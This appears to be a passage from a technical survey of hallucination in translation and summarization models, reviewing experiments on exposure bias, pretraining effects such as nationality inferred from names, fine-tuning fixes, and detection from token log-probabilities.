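During ordinary fine-tuning, the decoder always continues a correct prefix taken from the reference. At inference, it continues its own output, which may contain a mistake. This mismatch is called *exposure bias*. A model trained only on correct prefixes may learn to rely too heavily on the prefix, so that one wrong word leads it further away from the source.

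Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this with *minimum risk training*, which lets the model learn from its own translations. For each source sentence the model samples a small set $S$ of translations, four in this experiment, and training minimizes their expected loss:

$$\sum_{\tilde{y} \in S} \tilde{P}(\tilde{y} \mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde{y}, y^*)$$

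$\tilde{P}$ is the model's probability for a translation, rescaled so that the probabilities in the set add up to one, and $\Delta$ is one minus the translation's BLEU score against the reference. If two equally likely translations have losses of 0.2 and 0.9, the expected loss is 0.55. If their probabilities change to 0.8 and 0.2, the expected loss falls to 0.34.

The researchers trained German-English models on medical text and tested them on computer manuals and other IT text, laws, the Koran and subtitles. Two native German speakers judged the translations. A translation counted as hallucinated if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The table gives the hallucination rates on the unfamiliar text for three beam sizes. The beam size is the number of partial outputs the search keeps.

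| Training | Beam 1 | Beam 4 | Beam 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| Log-loss, then minimum risk | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| Smoothed log-loss | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| Smoothed log-loss, then minimum risk | 24% | 26% | 32% |

Minimum risk training lowered the hallucination rate in every comparison, by about a fifth at the usual beam size of 4. But the subject of the text had a much larger effect. On medical text, the same models hallucinated in only 1% to 2% of translations without minimum risk training.

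One sentence from the Koran says not to listen to those who deny the truth. The ordinary model translated it as "Do not drive or use machines", a phrase from medicine leaflets. After minimum risk training, the model produced "Do not apply to dleugner", which contains a garbled form of the German word for "deniers". The annotators judged this version less fluent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from translations that are still wrong but no longer fluent enough to count as hallucinations.

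To see why errors continue once they have started, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities of correct translations with those of random sentences from the medical test set. The ordinary model assigned clearly higher probability to the correct translation only for the first few words. After that, it assigned about the same probability to the next word of either sentence. A wide beam can therefore favour a hallucination, just as it favours copies of the source. Minimum risk training widened the gap in favour of the correct translation.

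The training data and the starting model were the same in each comparison, so the difference must come from the added training. However, the comparisons do not isolate the effect of exposure bias, because minimum risk training both replaces correct prefixes with the model's own and scores whole sentences instead of single words. Either change could have reduced hallucination.

### How much the model relies on its own prefix

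Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the reliance on the prefix directly. Their method starts with the score of the model's top choice for the next word and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share among the units that contributed to it, so the total stays constant until it reaches the input tokens. For each step $t$, the contributions then satisfy

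$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

The results are averages over 1,000 sentence pairs, from models trained on English-French translation. The source sentence's relative contribution to each prediction falls as the translation gets longer. This is normal, since a longer prefix leaves less uncertainty about what to translate next, and the model must do more to keep the translation fluent.

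They then replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated sentence. The source's share dropped sharply, even when the unrelated prefix was a single word. The exposure bias explanation predicts this drop, because a model with exposure bias would follow a misleading prefix instead of returning to the source.

When given unrelated prefixes, the model trained with minimum risk training relied on the source the most. A simpler method, replacing 10% of the words in the training prefixes with random ones, also increased reliance on the source, whereas replacing words in the source reduced it. The effect of replacing prefix words supports the role of exposure bias in particular, because this method makes prefixes less reliable without scoring whole sentences.

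A model's reliance on the prefix depends on the amount of training data as well as the training method. When Voita and colleagues increased the training set in steps from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs, with the same training objective, the models relied more on the source. However, the study did not count hallucinations, and a model that relies heavily on the source can still mistranslate it.

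### Exposure bias in pretrained models

Reducing exposure bias does not help much if training still pulls the model towards unfaithful references. Lee, Goka and Ko (2025), in *BRIDO*, found this with an earlier method called BRIO. BRIO has PEGASUS or BART write several candidate summaries and ranks them by their ROUGE score against the reference. If candidate $S_i$ ranks above $S_j$, it adds the penalty

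$$\max(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + \lambda_{ij})$$

where $f$ is the log-probability of a candidate, adjusted for length, and $\lambda_{ij}$ is a margin. The penalty disappears once the model prefers the better candidate by at least that margin.

Lee and colleagues kept this procedure but ranked the candidates mainly by how similar they were to one another. They reasoned that correct details should appear in many candidates, while invented ones should vary. They used two automatic scores, both higher for more faithful summaries. QAFactEval compares answers to questions about the summary with answers from the article, and G-Eval uses a large language model to rate the summary.

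| Summaries | QAFactEval, XSum | G-Eval, XSum | QAFactEval, CNN/DailyMail | G-Eval, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.05 | 3.62 | 4.55 | 4.42 |
| BRIO | 1.96 | 3.68 | 4.07 | 4.45 |
| BRIDO | 2.03 | 3.80 | 4.39 | 4.55 |
| References | 1.71 | 3.70 | 3.46 | 4.43 |

The original model is PEGASUS on XSum and BART on CNN/DailyMail. BRIO brought both models' summaries closer to the references but lowered their QAFactEval scores. BRIDO scored better than BRIO on both G-Eval and QAFactEval, which suggests that the choice of target matters as well as exposure to the model's own outputs. It is less clear whether BRIDO improved on the original models, because G-Eval scores rose but these QAFactEval scores did not.

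Exposure bias also appears in current decoder-only models. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on reasoning texts written by larger teacher models. As the sequences grew longer, the student's predictions after its own text differed more and more from its predictions after the teacher's text. When the teacher corrected the student's own writing, the teacher's predictions also drifted because it had to continue unfamiliar text. These measurements do not show how many hallucinations the growing mismatch causes.

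Training on a model's own answers can also reduce the mismatch. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to answer questions about a television manual. They trained one version on Llama-3's own answers and another on answers from the stronger GPT-4o, which corrected both sets. Three annotators found 7 hallucinations in 100 answers from the first version and 9 from the second, compared with 13 from the model before fine-tuning.

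The researchers suggest that the more familiar wording of Llama's own data made up for its lower quality. That is possible, but the two datasets differed in more than familiarity, and a difference of two answers in 100 is too small to show that either worked better.

### Training against unsupported spans

Recent methods also teach a model what not to write. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, collected about 112,000 summaries by four decoder-only models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o marked the unsupported spans. The baseline models learned only from summaries without marked spans, and the researchers compared them with three ways of using the others:

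- *Gradient ascent* reverses the usual loss on each hallucinated token, so training minimizes $\log p$ instead of $-\log p$.
- *Unlikelihood training* minimizes $-\log(1-p)$, which also lowers the token's probability.
- *Task vector negation* trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts part of the second's.

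The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations. AlignScore is another automatic measure of faithfulness.

| Training | G-Eval | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries only | 4.581 | 0.900 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.641 | 0.918 |
| Unlikelihood training | 4.749 | 0.918 |
| Task vector negation | 4.760 | 0.928 |

Gradient ascent worked only when hallucinated tokens had a very small weight. Larger weights could destroy the model's ability to write coherent text, probably because $\log p$ has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering a token's probability. Unlikelihood training was the most stable method, and its loss reaches zero when the token's probability does.

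All the scores are automatic, and GPT-4o both marked the training data and produced the G-Eval ratings. AlignScore, which does not use GPT-4o, also improved. A third measure, BARTScore, mostly got worse, but Huang and colleagues suspect it is unsuitable here because it rewards high token probabilities.

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that turned summaries of hospital stays into instructions for patients. The first was only prompted, and the second was fine-tuned on instructions written by clinicians. For the third, a program flagged medical terms that the notes did not support, the model revised its text, and preference training then taught it to favour the revision over the original. Clinicians counted the errors in the resulting instructions.

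| Training | Unsupported details | Contradictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning on clinicians' texts | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Preference training | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Fine-tuning on the references more than doubled the unsupported details but left contradictions almost unchanged. Unsupported medications rose from 1 to 8 and procedures from 2 to 11, while the text became more fluent. The clinicians who wrote the references presumably knew things about their patients that were not in the notes, much as the BBC journalists who wrote XSum's summaries knew more than the source text included. Preference training removed most of the unsupported details but did not reduce the net number of contradictions.

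The clinicians did not know which model wrote each text, so the result does not depend on the program that chose the training pairs. But Seethakantha and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on corrected references, which would have shown how much of the increase came from the references' content.

A change of method can also help without any labels for hallucinations. Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, fine-tuned BART on XSum and tested it on articles in which people's names had been replaced with names associated with other countries. BART sometimes guessed a nationality from the name, for example calling a footballer named Ram Gupta Indian. To discourage this, the researchers changed the encoder's output $e$ slightly during training:

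$$e' = e + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e}\right)$$

This moves each value in the direction that increases the loss $\mathcal{L}$, and the model must then produce the same reference from the altered version. The share of summaries with a wrong nationality fell from 5.6% to 1.8% overall, and from 13.4% to 4.4% for Asian nationalities. ROUGE-1 also fell, from 43.5 to 40.0. The model may have become less sensitive to names, or it may have mentioned nationalities less often.

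### Weighing data against method

The experiments differ in what they changed, so their results can't be ranked by size.

| Experiment | Changed | Held fixed | Errors counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted noise (Raunak and colleagues) | added training pairs | model design and method | people |
| Clinical fine-tuning (Seethakantha and colleagues) | whether the model trained on references | pretrained model | clinicians |
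| Minimum risk training (Wang and Sennrich) | objective and prefixes | data and starting model | people |
| BRIO and BRIDO (Lee and colleagues) | how candidates were ranked | original model and type of loss | automatic scores |
| Token loss truncation (Goyal and colleagues) | which reference words counted | references and pretrained model | a detector |
| Altered encoder output (Gupta and colleagues) | method | data and pretrained model | automatic check |

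The planted-noise experiment is the strongest evidence that bad data alone can cause hallucination, because the model trained without the noise produced no hallucinations on the same sentences. For summaries, the best evidence is indirect. Loss truncation and preference training both worked by weakening the influence of unsupported details, so their success is evidence about the data as much as the method.

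Bad references explain additions better than they explain misreadings of the source (intrinsic errors). Misreadings were far more common in the output of the systems that Maynez and colleagues tested on XSum than in the references. In the clinical study, the number of contradictions stayed at seven or eight regardless of training. Exposure bias could account for some intrinsic errors, but Wang and Sennrich studied translations that were unrelated to the source, not small distortions of it.

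A more decisive experiment would fine-tune the same pretrained model on original and corrected XSum references, with and without minimum risk training, and have people count both kinds of hallucination. None of these studies did that, and even that experiment would not fully explain the differences between models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned both Flan-T5 and BART on XSum in the ordinary way, but in the nationality test Flan-T5 gave a wrong nationality in 0.8% of summaries and BART in 5.6%. The two models differ in size, design and what they learned before fine-tuning.

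## Experiments on what pretraining contributes

In the annotated comparisons, pretrained models hallucinated less than models without pretraining, in XSum summaries and in Chinese-English translation. But pretrained summarizers also add first names, job titles and nationalities that are not in the article, which they must have learned during training. Models may learn from pretraining to use the source, but also learn associations that can override it.

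### A pretrained decoder in translation

The comparison between mBART and an unpretrained Transformer varied the size of the network as well as its training. *Understanding and Improving Sequence-to-Sequence Pretraining for Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) kept the size constant by comparing three versions of a network with twelve encoder layers and twelve decoder layers, each fine-tuned on 610,000 English-German sentence pairs. The first version started with only mBART's word vectors, the second also had its encoder, and the third had both its encoder and decoder.

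Two annotators counted the errors in 100 German-to-English translations. In a separate English-to-German test, the researchers damaged the source sentences by inserting one token at the start or masking random spans. They counted a hallucination when the original translation was usable but the new one had almost no overlap with it (a BLEU score below 3).

| Taken from mBART | Mistranslations | Omissions | Unneeded additions | Hallucinated after an extra token | Hallucinated after masking |
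|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 45 | 25 | 0 | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Word vectors and encoder | 21 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Word vectors, encoder and decoder | 15 | 3 | 0 | 7.8% | 15.5% |

Pretraining cut mistranslations by two thirds, and most of that gain came from the encoder. Adding the pretrained decoder reduced errors a little further on normal sentences but made the model much more likely to hallucinate on masked ones. The two tests used opposite translation directions, so their results are not perfectly comparable. From German into English, masking caused hallucinations in 1.3% of translations without the pretrained encoder and decoder and in 4.9% with them, a smaller but still clear rise.

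The likely reason is a stronger language prior. When the researchers repeated Wang and Sennrich's test with random sentences, the version with the pretrained decoder gave unrelated German sentences much higher probabilities than the other two did. Pretraining had taught the decoder what good German looks like, but not how to connect German sentences with English ones.

The 15.5% probably includes some outputs that are not invented content, because a model that copies the English source instead of translating it would also score below 3. With a beam of 100, the version with the pretrained decoder copied 19.4% of its output tokens from the source, compared with 13% to 14% for the others. *On the Shortcut Learning in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2024) reports that pretraining also contributes to output in the wrong language, which this test would count too.

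Fine-tuning can remove much of the weakness. Wang and colleagues damaged a tenth of the words in some source sentences, kept the correct translations, and fine-tuned on one part of this data mixed with nine parts of clean data. This lowered the hallucination rate after masking from 15.5% to 5.7% without reducing translation quality on normal sentences.

### Learning to copy from meaningless text

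Pretraining might help a summarizer because it teaches facts and grammar, or simply because it trains the network to turn one text into another. Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, tested this by pretraining a small T5 on nonsense. They drew each word at random from 5,000 three-letter strings such as "aaa" and "baa", so the text contained neither facts nor grammar. They trained the model to perform simple operations on these texts, such as copying the first sentence or every sentence with a certain keyword.

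The table gives ROUGE-1 scores after fine-tuning. The researchers used only 10,000 training examples each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The Rotowire task is to write match reports from basketball statistics, and the Rotten Tomatoes task is to summarize film reviews.

| Pretraining | CNN/DailyMail | Rotowire | XSum | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 4.0 | 15.5 | 10.2 |
| Operations on nonsense | 35.2 | 39.1 | 20.4 | 15.7 |
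| The same operations on Wikipedia text | 34.1 | 38.6 | 22.3 | 19.2 |
| Standard T5 | 39.4 | 37.5 | 29.2 | 24.7 |

On CNN/DailyMail and Rotowire, pretraining on nonsense text produced on average 95% of the improvement that standard T5 gets from pretraining, but on XSum and Rotten Tomatoes it produced only 37%.

Much of the benefit seems to come from practice in copying. In one variant, the model received nonsense text with a masked span and had to write out the whole text, including the visible words. This raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail to 34.5. When the model had to write only the missing words, which were unpredictable, the score stayed at 10.2. PtGen, which can copy words by design, reached 29.7 without pretraining and gained nothing from pretraining on nonsense.

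Pretraining could plausibly protect against hallucination by teaching a model to copy, since the model could then take a name from the article instead of guessing it. But Krishna and colleagues report only ROUGE, and standard T5 could raise its ROUGE score on XSum by guessing details that the article lacks. Its lead on XSum could come from knowledge, but it could also come from the amount of pretraining, which far exceeded the 100,000 examples used for each of the other models. Among models pretrained on 100,000 examples, using Wikipedia text instead of nonsense added only about two ROUGE points on XSum.

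### Nationalities inferred from names

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, traced one kind of hallucination to an association in the pretrained model. They collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people, which state each person's nationality. They replaced each person's name with the name of someone from another country and left the rest unchanged. They used 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries.

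One biography describes the sprinter Antoine Richard as a former athlete from France. After the researchers changed his name to Naoki Tsukahara, BART generated a summary in which he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother. The researchers counted a summary as a hallucination if it gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the text.

The table shows the rates by the region the new name came from. It includes a 2025 retest by Gupta and colleagues on the same data. Their method for reducing these errors altered the encoder's output during training. All the models learned to summarize from XSum.

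| Model | American | European | Asian | African | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% | 12.9% |
| BART, adapters only | 2.1% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 1.4% | 6.7% |
| BART, last decoder layer only | 0.7% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| PEGASUS | 0.6% | 1.4% | 4.6% | 1.6% | not given |
| BART, 2025 retest | 0.8% | 7.6% | 13.4% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Flan-T5, 2025 retest | 0.03% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

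Rates vary widely between pairs of countries. BART followed the name in 66% of Japanese biographies given a Vietnamese name, but in none given a Tanzanian name. It also followed European names more often in Asian and African biographies (21%) than in American and European ones (6%), where "American" covers the United States, Cuba and Brazil.

These figures come from a stress test with swapped names, and they measure how often BART follows the association between name and nationality when the article contradicts it. In ordinary news, most people have names that are common in their own country, so the same association would often lead BART to add a correct nationality.

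#### Evidence that the association comes from pretraining

To measure the association before fine-tuning, Ladhak and colleagues gave the pretrained models a sentence stating that a person "is a citizen of" a country, with the country's name masked. BART ranked the expected country first for 71% of Asian names, 55% of European names, 35% of African names and 14% of American names. PEGASUS was right less often for every region, but also did best on Asian names.

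The countries that the pretrained models guessed well tended to be the ones they later hallucinated. The rank correlation across countries was about 0.8 for both BART and PEGASUS. When the researchers fine-tuned BART on other datasets, the correlation was higher, at 0.91 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.94 for *New York Times* articles, although the hallucination rates fell. Three different training sets produced much the same ranking of countries, so XSum is unlikely to be the main source of that ranking.

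Memorized biographies are not a good explanation either. When the researchers repeated the test with names not taken from Wikipedia, the rates were still 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese names, compared with 4% for German and 2% for French.

Still, the evidence is a correlation across about fifteen countries, and the study did not include an unpretrained model. The association is also not enough by itself to cause the error, since BART guessed African nationalities more than twice as often as American ones but hallucinated both at nearly the same low rate.

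#### What fine-tuning changes

PEGASUS copied passages of about 8.5 tokens on average, compared with about 2 for BART. A model that copies "a former athlete from France" takes the country from the source instead of generating one. This difference in copying probably explains more of the gap in hallucination rates than the strength of the models' associations between names and countries does. For Asian names, PEGASUS's hallucination rate was about a sixth of BART's, but its accuracy in predicting the country was still more than half of BART's.

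The fine-tuning method also made a large difference. Training only adapters, which are small extra layers, halved BART's rate, even though the original weights, which contain the association, stayed the same. The adapter version also copied slightly less than ordinary BART, so more copying cannot explain the lower rate. One possible explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning on XSum teaches the whole network to add background details, and the association then determines which ones. Training only the last decoder layer lowered the rate further, but that version copied more than twice as much as ordinary BART.

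Ladhak and colleagues conclude that these choices change how often the errors occur but not which nationalities they affect more. This holds for the main pattern, in which Asian names always had the highest error rate and European names usually had the second highest. The smaller differences are less stable, and American and African names swapped ranks when only the adapters were trained.

In their 2025 retest, Gupta and colleagues found the same main pattern, but the overall error rate was less than half as high. They fine-tuned their own copy of BART, while the 2023 study used one that was already available. Their definition of an error was, if anything, broader, because it covered any nationality that differed from the article's. Error rates can therefore differ as much between two fine-tuned copies of BART as between ordinary fine-tuning and adapters, so any single rate is a poor estimate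 of the effect of pretraining.

Gupta and colleagues also tried adding paraphrased articles to the training data, made by translating the originals into German and back. This lowered BART's overall rate to 4.0%, a smaller reduction than altering the encoder's output achieved. Asian names still had the highest rate under both methods, followed by European names. The researchers suggest that Flan-T5 did well because it was trained on instructions, but they did not test ordinary T5 for comparison.

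The altered training did not stop other kinds of additions either. A model trained the same way on a different dataset summarized an article about a church shooting in Texas and added that three more people had been wounded.

### Which words need the source

Nationality is one narrow type of detail. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, looked at every token that BART wrote. They first had a fine-tuned BART summarize an article. At each step they then compared three predictions for the next token, all based on the same summary so far:

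1. the fine-tuned model with the full article
2. the fine-tuned model with no article
3. the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, with no article

They measured how far each of the last two was from the first by the L1 distance,

$$D(P,Q) = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

which adds up the differences in probability over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 2 if they have no token in common.

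The main example is a summary of an article about the 2016 London mayoral election. After "Sadiq", BART gives "Khan" a probability of 0.99 with or without the article, so the distance is close to 0. After "David", it gives "Cameron" a probability of 0.99 with the article and 0.01 without it. The probability of "Cameron" changes by 0.98, and the probabilities of all other tokens change by at least 0.98 in total, so the distance is at least 1.96.

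The two distances place each token in a group. The table gives the results for XSum.

| Group | Pretrained model, no article | Fine-tuned model, no article | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the source | over 0.5 | over 0.5 | 69.6% |
| Like a language model | under 0.5 | under 0.5 | 17.6% |
| Traced to pretraining | under 0.5 | over 1.5 | 2.5% |
| Traced to fine-tuning | over 1.5 | under 0.5 | 2.1% |

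The remaining 8% or so fall between the groups. Xu and Durrett chose the boundaries by eye, but most tokens are far enough from a boundary that shifting it slightly would make little difference.

These figures do not measure the share of hallucinated tokens. Half of the language-model-like tokens are prepositions, articles and similar words. The group also includes "Khan", which is faithful because the article discusses him.

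A word can also depend on the source and still be wrong. One article says that the Olympics in Brazil will be the last for the horse Valegro, ridden by Charlotte Dujardin. In BART's summary, Dujardin is the one retiring. BART's prediction of the word that the researchers examined required two of the article's sentences, so by this method the source was essential. This is an intrinsic hallucination, which the method cannot distinguish from a correct use of the article.

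Additions can also depend on the source. Another summary says that "Laura Atherton" won the UCI Mountain Bike World Cup. The abbreviation "UCI" (the sport's governing body) is correct but does not appear in the article. BART gave it a probability of at most 0.16 when shown any one of the sentences the paper prints, but 0.71 when shown two of them together. The article apparently prompted the model to produce a term it already associated with such events. The first name is wrong, since the champion was Rachel Atherton, but the paper does not comment on this.

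"Cameron" is a similar case. When the researchers showed the model only the word "minister" from the article, the probability of "Cameron" rose from 0.01 to 0.90. That word does not give the name, so the model must have supplied the connection itself. The 69.6% therefore includes an unknown number of tokens for which the source is only a cue.

#### Memorized text

The two smallest groups are words traced to pretraining and words traced to fine-tuning. Those traced to pretraining were more common on CNN/DailyMail. After a sentence about a woman who was "desperate to emulate Kylie", the pretrained model gave "Jenner" a probability of 0.99 without the article as input. The fine-tuned model, also without the article, instead predicted the beginning of "Minogue".

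The original article does contain "Jenner", and the model was probably pretrained on that article. Xu and Durrett searched OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and found overlapping text for 4.5% of the CNN/DailyMail test examples. They could not confirm exactly which pages BART had trained on. If it had trained on these articles, its faithfulness on the test set may come partly from memorizing them.

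Words traced to fine-tuning often come from stock phrases. About 0.5% of XSum summaries begin with the phrase about "our series of letters from African journalists", which Steen and Markert found BART adding to summaries of unrelated articles. This phrase fairly clearly comes from fine-tuning, because it is common in XSum summaries and the pretrained model does not predict it.

### Where true additions come from

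About half of the entities that BART added to XSum summaries were true. Cao and colleagues found that many of these more likely came from XSum than from pretraining. They trained two models to fill in a missing entity in a summary, given the article. Both models started from BART, but one was trained on XSum and the other on CNN/DailyMail, so any knowledge from pretraining should appear in both.

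The two models gave similar probabilities to entities that the article supported. For the true additions they often disagreed, and the XSum model gave many of them a high probability while the CNN/DailyMail model gave them a very low one. The researchers scored each entity by

$$\sigma = \log \frac{p_{\text{XSum}}}{p_{\text{CNN/DM}}}$$

and then counted how often it appeared in the ten most similar training articles from each dataset.

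| True additions | Average appearances, XSum | Average appearances, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Much likelier under the XSum model (σ of 5 or more) | 2.19 | 0.77 |
| No likelier under the XSum model (σ of 0 or less) | 2.85 | 2.46 |

With natural logarithms, a σ of 5 means that the XSum model assigned the entity a probability at least 148 times as high. These entities appeared almost three times as often in similar XSum articles, as one would expect if the model had learned them there.

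But the summaries in the two datasets also differ in style. XSum summaries often introduce people by their full name and title, so the XSum model may be better at producing facts that both models learned in pretraining. The second row is also ambiguous, because its entities are common in both datasets and the model could have learned them at either stage. Cao and colleagues conclude only that many true additions come from XSum, and they do not estimate the share.

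*Investigating Pretrained Language Models for Graph-to-Text Generation* (Ribeiro, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem with BART and T5 on another task, describing sets of simple facts, such as a country and its capital. The researchers trained one small T5 on facts in the normal order and another on the same words in random order, which removed the information about how the words were related. Shuffling lowered the BLEU score only from 63.4 to 61.5 on facts from Wikipedia, but from 36.8 to 15.6 on a dataset of more specific and complex sentences.

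The models could therefore reconstruct common knowledge missing from the input, and sometimes they did so even when the input contradicted it. Given the false statement that the United States is part of California, the T5 trained on shuffled facts wrote that California is part of the United States, while the other version repeated the false statement. When the input placed the United States in Amarillo, Texas, both versions reversed the statement.

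These outputs are factual hallucinations, but they are only a few chosen examples. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute them to facts the models had seen "during pretraining or fine-tuning", and their experiment could not show which of the two stages was responsible.

### Changing the pretraining task

If pretraining contributes to hallucination, a different pretraining task should reduce it. PEGASUS learns by reconstructing important sentences removed from a document. The original method chooses sentences that share many words with the rest of the document, but these can still contain facts that appear nowhere else in it. For example, if a text about a fire in Seattle has one sentence about a fire in Denver, the model may have to produce the Denver fire from the text about Seattle. Fine-tuning on XSum has the same problem when the reference summaries contain unsupported details.

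Wan and Bansal (2022), in *FACTPEGASUS*, changed how the sentence is chosen. They added the verdict of FactCC, a classifier that judges whether one text is consistent with another, to the word-overlap score:

$$s_i = \text{ROUGE}(x_i, D \setminus x_i) + \text{FactCC}(x_i, D \setminus x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a sentence and $D \setminus x_i$ is the rest of the document. The model learned to generate only the highest-scoring sentence, whereas the original method removes 30% of the sentences.

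The researchers tested both versions on XSum before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning on references in which a program had replaced or deleted names that the article did not support. They estimated the errors with a second automatic detector that was not used in pretraining.

| Pretraining task | Fine-tuning | Tokens with an error | Sentences with an error | ROUGE-L |
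|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 9.0% | 43.6% | 23.5 |
| Changed | none | 7.7% | 38.9% | 24.2 |
| Original | ordinary | 12.3% | 60.0% | 33.2 |
| Changed | ordinary | 12.3% | 59.3% | 33.0 |
| Changed | corrected references | 6.1% | 39.0% | 31.2 |

The new pretraining task helped before fine-tuning, but ordinary fine-tuning on XSum removed nearly all of the benefit. The summaries started to become less faithful after as few as ten ordinary training examples. Correcting the references had a much larger effect than changing the pretraining task.

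The complete system also learned to distinguish faithful summaries from altered ones, and it marked the input the same way as in pretraining. These additions changed the automatic scores very little. Human judges assessed summaries of 100 articles and found 39.7% of those from the complete system factual, compared with 27.3% for the version with the original pretraining task and ordinary fine-tuning. This comparison confirms that the whole system works, but it does not show how much the new pretraining task contributed.

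### Why the causes do not divide into shares

A wrong nationality requires both an association between a name and a country and a tendency to add details. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model adds a nationality of its own in 20% of summaries and follows the person's name in 70% of those cases. The error rate is then

$$0.20 \times 0.70 = 14\%$$

Removing either cause, pretraining or fine-tuning, would eliminate the errors. Each is therefore responsible for all of them, so it makes no sense to attribute, say, 40% to pretraining and 60% to fine-tuning.

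In these experiments, the effect of pretraining depended on the fine-tuning that followed. Wan and Bansal's changed pretraining task lowered the share of sentences with an error by 4.7 percentage points before fine-tuning, but by only 0.7 points after ordinary fine-tuning. In English-German translation, using mBART's encoder and decoder raised the hallucination rate after masking from 2.4% to 15.5% with 610,000 training pairs, but only from 2.6% to 3.3% with 36.8 million.

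The experiments also lack comparisons that would isolate the effect of pretraining. Xu and Durrett ran a fine-tuned BART without an input article, and Cao and colleagues compared two models, but all three models had been both pretrained and fine-tuned. None of these studies removed a fact from the pretraining text and then checked whether the summarizer still added it.

Pretraining seems to protect models most when there is little data for the task. In the German-English test, it reduced mistranslations per 100 sentences from 45 to 15 with the small training set, and from 9 to 0 with the large one. But damaged input disrupted the pretrained models more easily, and swapped names led BART to contradict articles that stated the correct nationality.

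Fine-tuning is easier to change than pretraining. Correcting the references, using adapters and damaging the training inputs each cut the error rate by about half or more. However, none of the methods tested on swapped names removed the higher error rate for Asian names, and Ladhak and colleagues suggest that doing so may require changes to pretraining.

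## Detection from the model's own probabilities and attention

While an encoder-decoder model generates text, it computes a probability for every token and an attention weight for every position in the source. Several detectors use these numbers to detect hallucinations. They need no second model and usually add little computation, because the model has already produced the numbers. But they need access to the model's internal values, which many commercial services do not offer.

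### Average log-probability

The simplest signal is the average log-probability of the tokens in the output:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

A low average means the model gave a low probability to much of what it wrote. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 have an average log-probability of −0.14, and replacing the 0.8 with 0.05 lowers it to −1.07. Dividing by the length $T$ keeps outputs from scoring worse simply because they are long.

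Guerreiro and colleagues compared this score with nine other detectors on their annotated German-English translations. It was the best method that works without a reference translation, and it matched COMET, a trained quality score that uses one. Several methods designed specifically for hallucinations did worse:

- Earlier studies treated heavy attention on the marker at the end of the source as a warning sign, but almost all the translations with this pattern were correct.
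- A rule that looks for repeated phrases made no false alarms but found only 32 of the 86 oscillatory translations.
- The detector that Zhou and colleagues trained on artificial replacements was among the worst. Its training examples were fluent sentences with a few wrong words, so they probably included nothing like a detached translation.

The comparison covers only translations that at least one of the ten methods flagged as suspicious, so it cannot show how many hallucinations all ten missed.

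Detection can also lead to correction. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations with low log-probability and had the model generate ten alternatives for each, with some of its units randomly switched off, then kept the one that scored highest for quality. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to about a third. Most of these hallucinations were therefore specific to one run, since the same model could also produce a good translation.

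In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) tested log-probability as a hallucination detector on translations from NLLB-200, an encoder-decoder model for 200 languages. The translations covered 18 directions, some with little training data. Log-probability performed more consistently across the directions than detectors that earlier studies had found to be better.

Their examples also show that a correct translation can score lower than a hallucinated one. NLLB correctly left the one-word text "Kemet." unchanged in Spanish, with an average log-probability of −2.76. It turned a date stamp into a sentence about a social security bill, with a higher score of −2.40. Any threshold that catches the hallucination also flags the correct translation. A low score may only mean that the text is short or contains a rare word.

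A high log-probability does not guarantee that the source supports the output. A model trained on references that often add a year missing from the source learns to give such years a high probability, so log-probability is least informative about the faults that are most common in the training data.

### An entity's probability with and without the source

Cao and colleagues built a classifier for the entities in BART's XSum summaries. It uses three features of each entity:

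- The *prior* is the probability of the entity given only the rest of the summary. Pretrained BART estimates it by filling in the gap.
- The *posterior* is the probability of the entity given the rest of the summary and the article. It comes from the gap-filling version of BART that Cao and colleagues trained on XSum.
- The *overlap* feature records whether the entity appears in the article.

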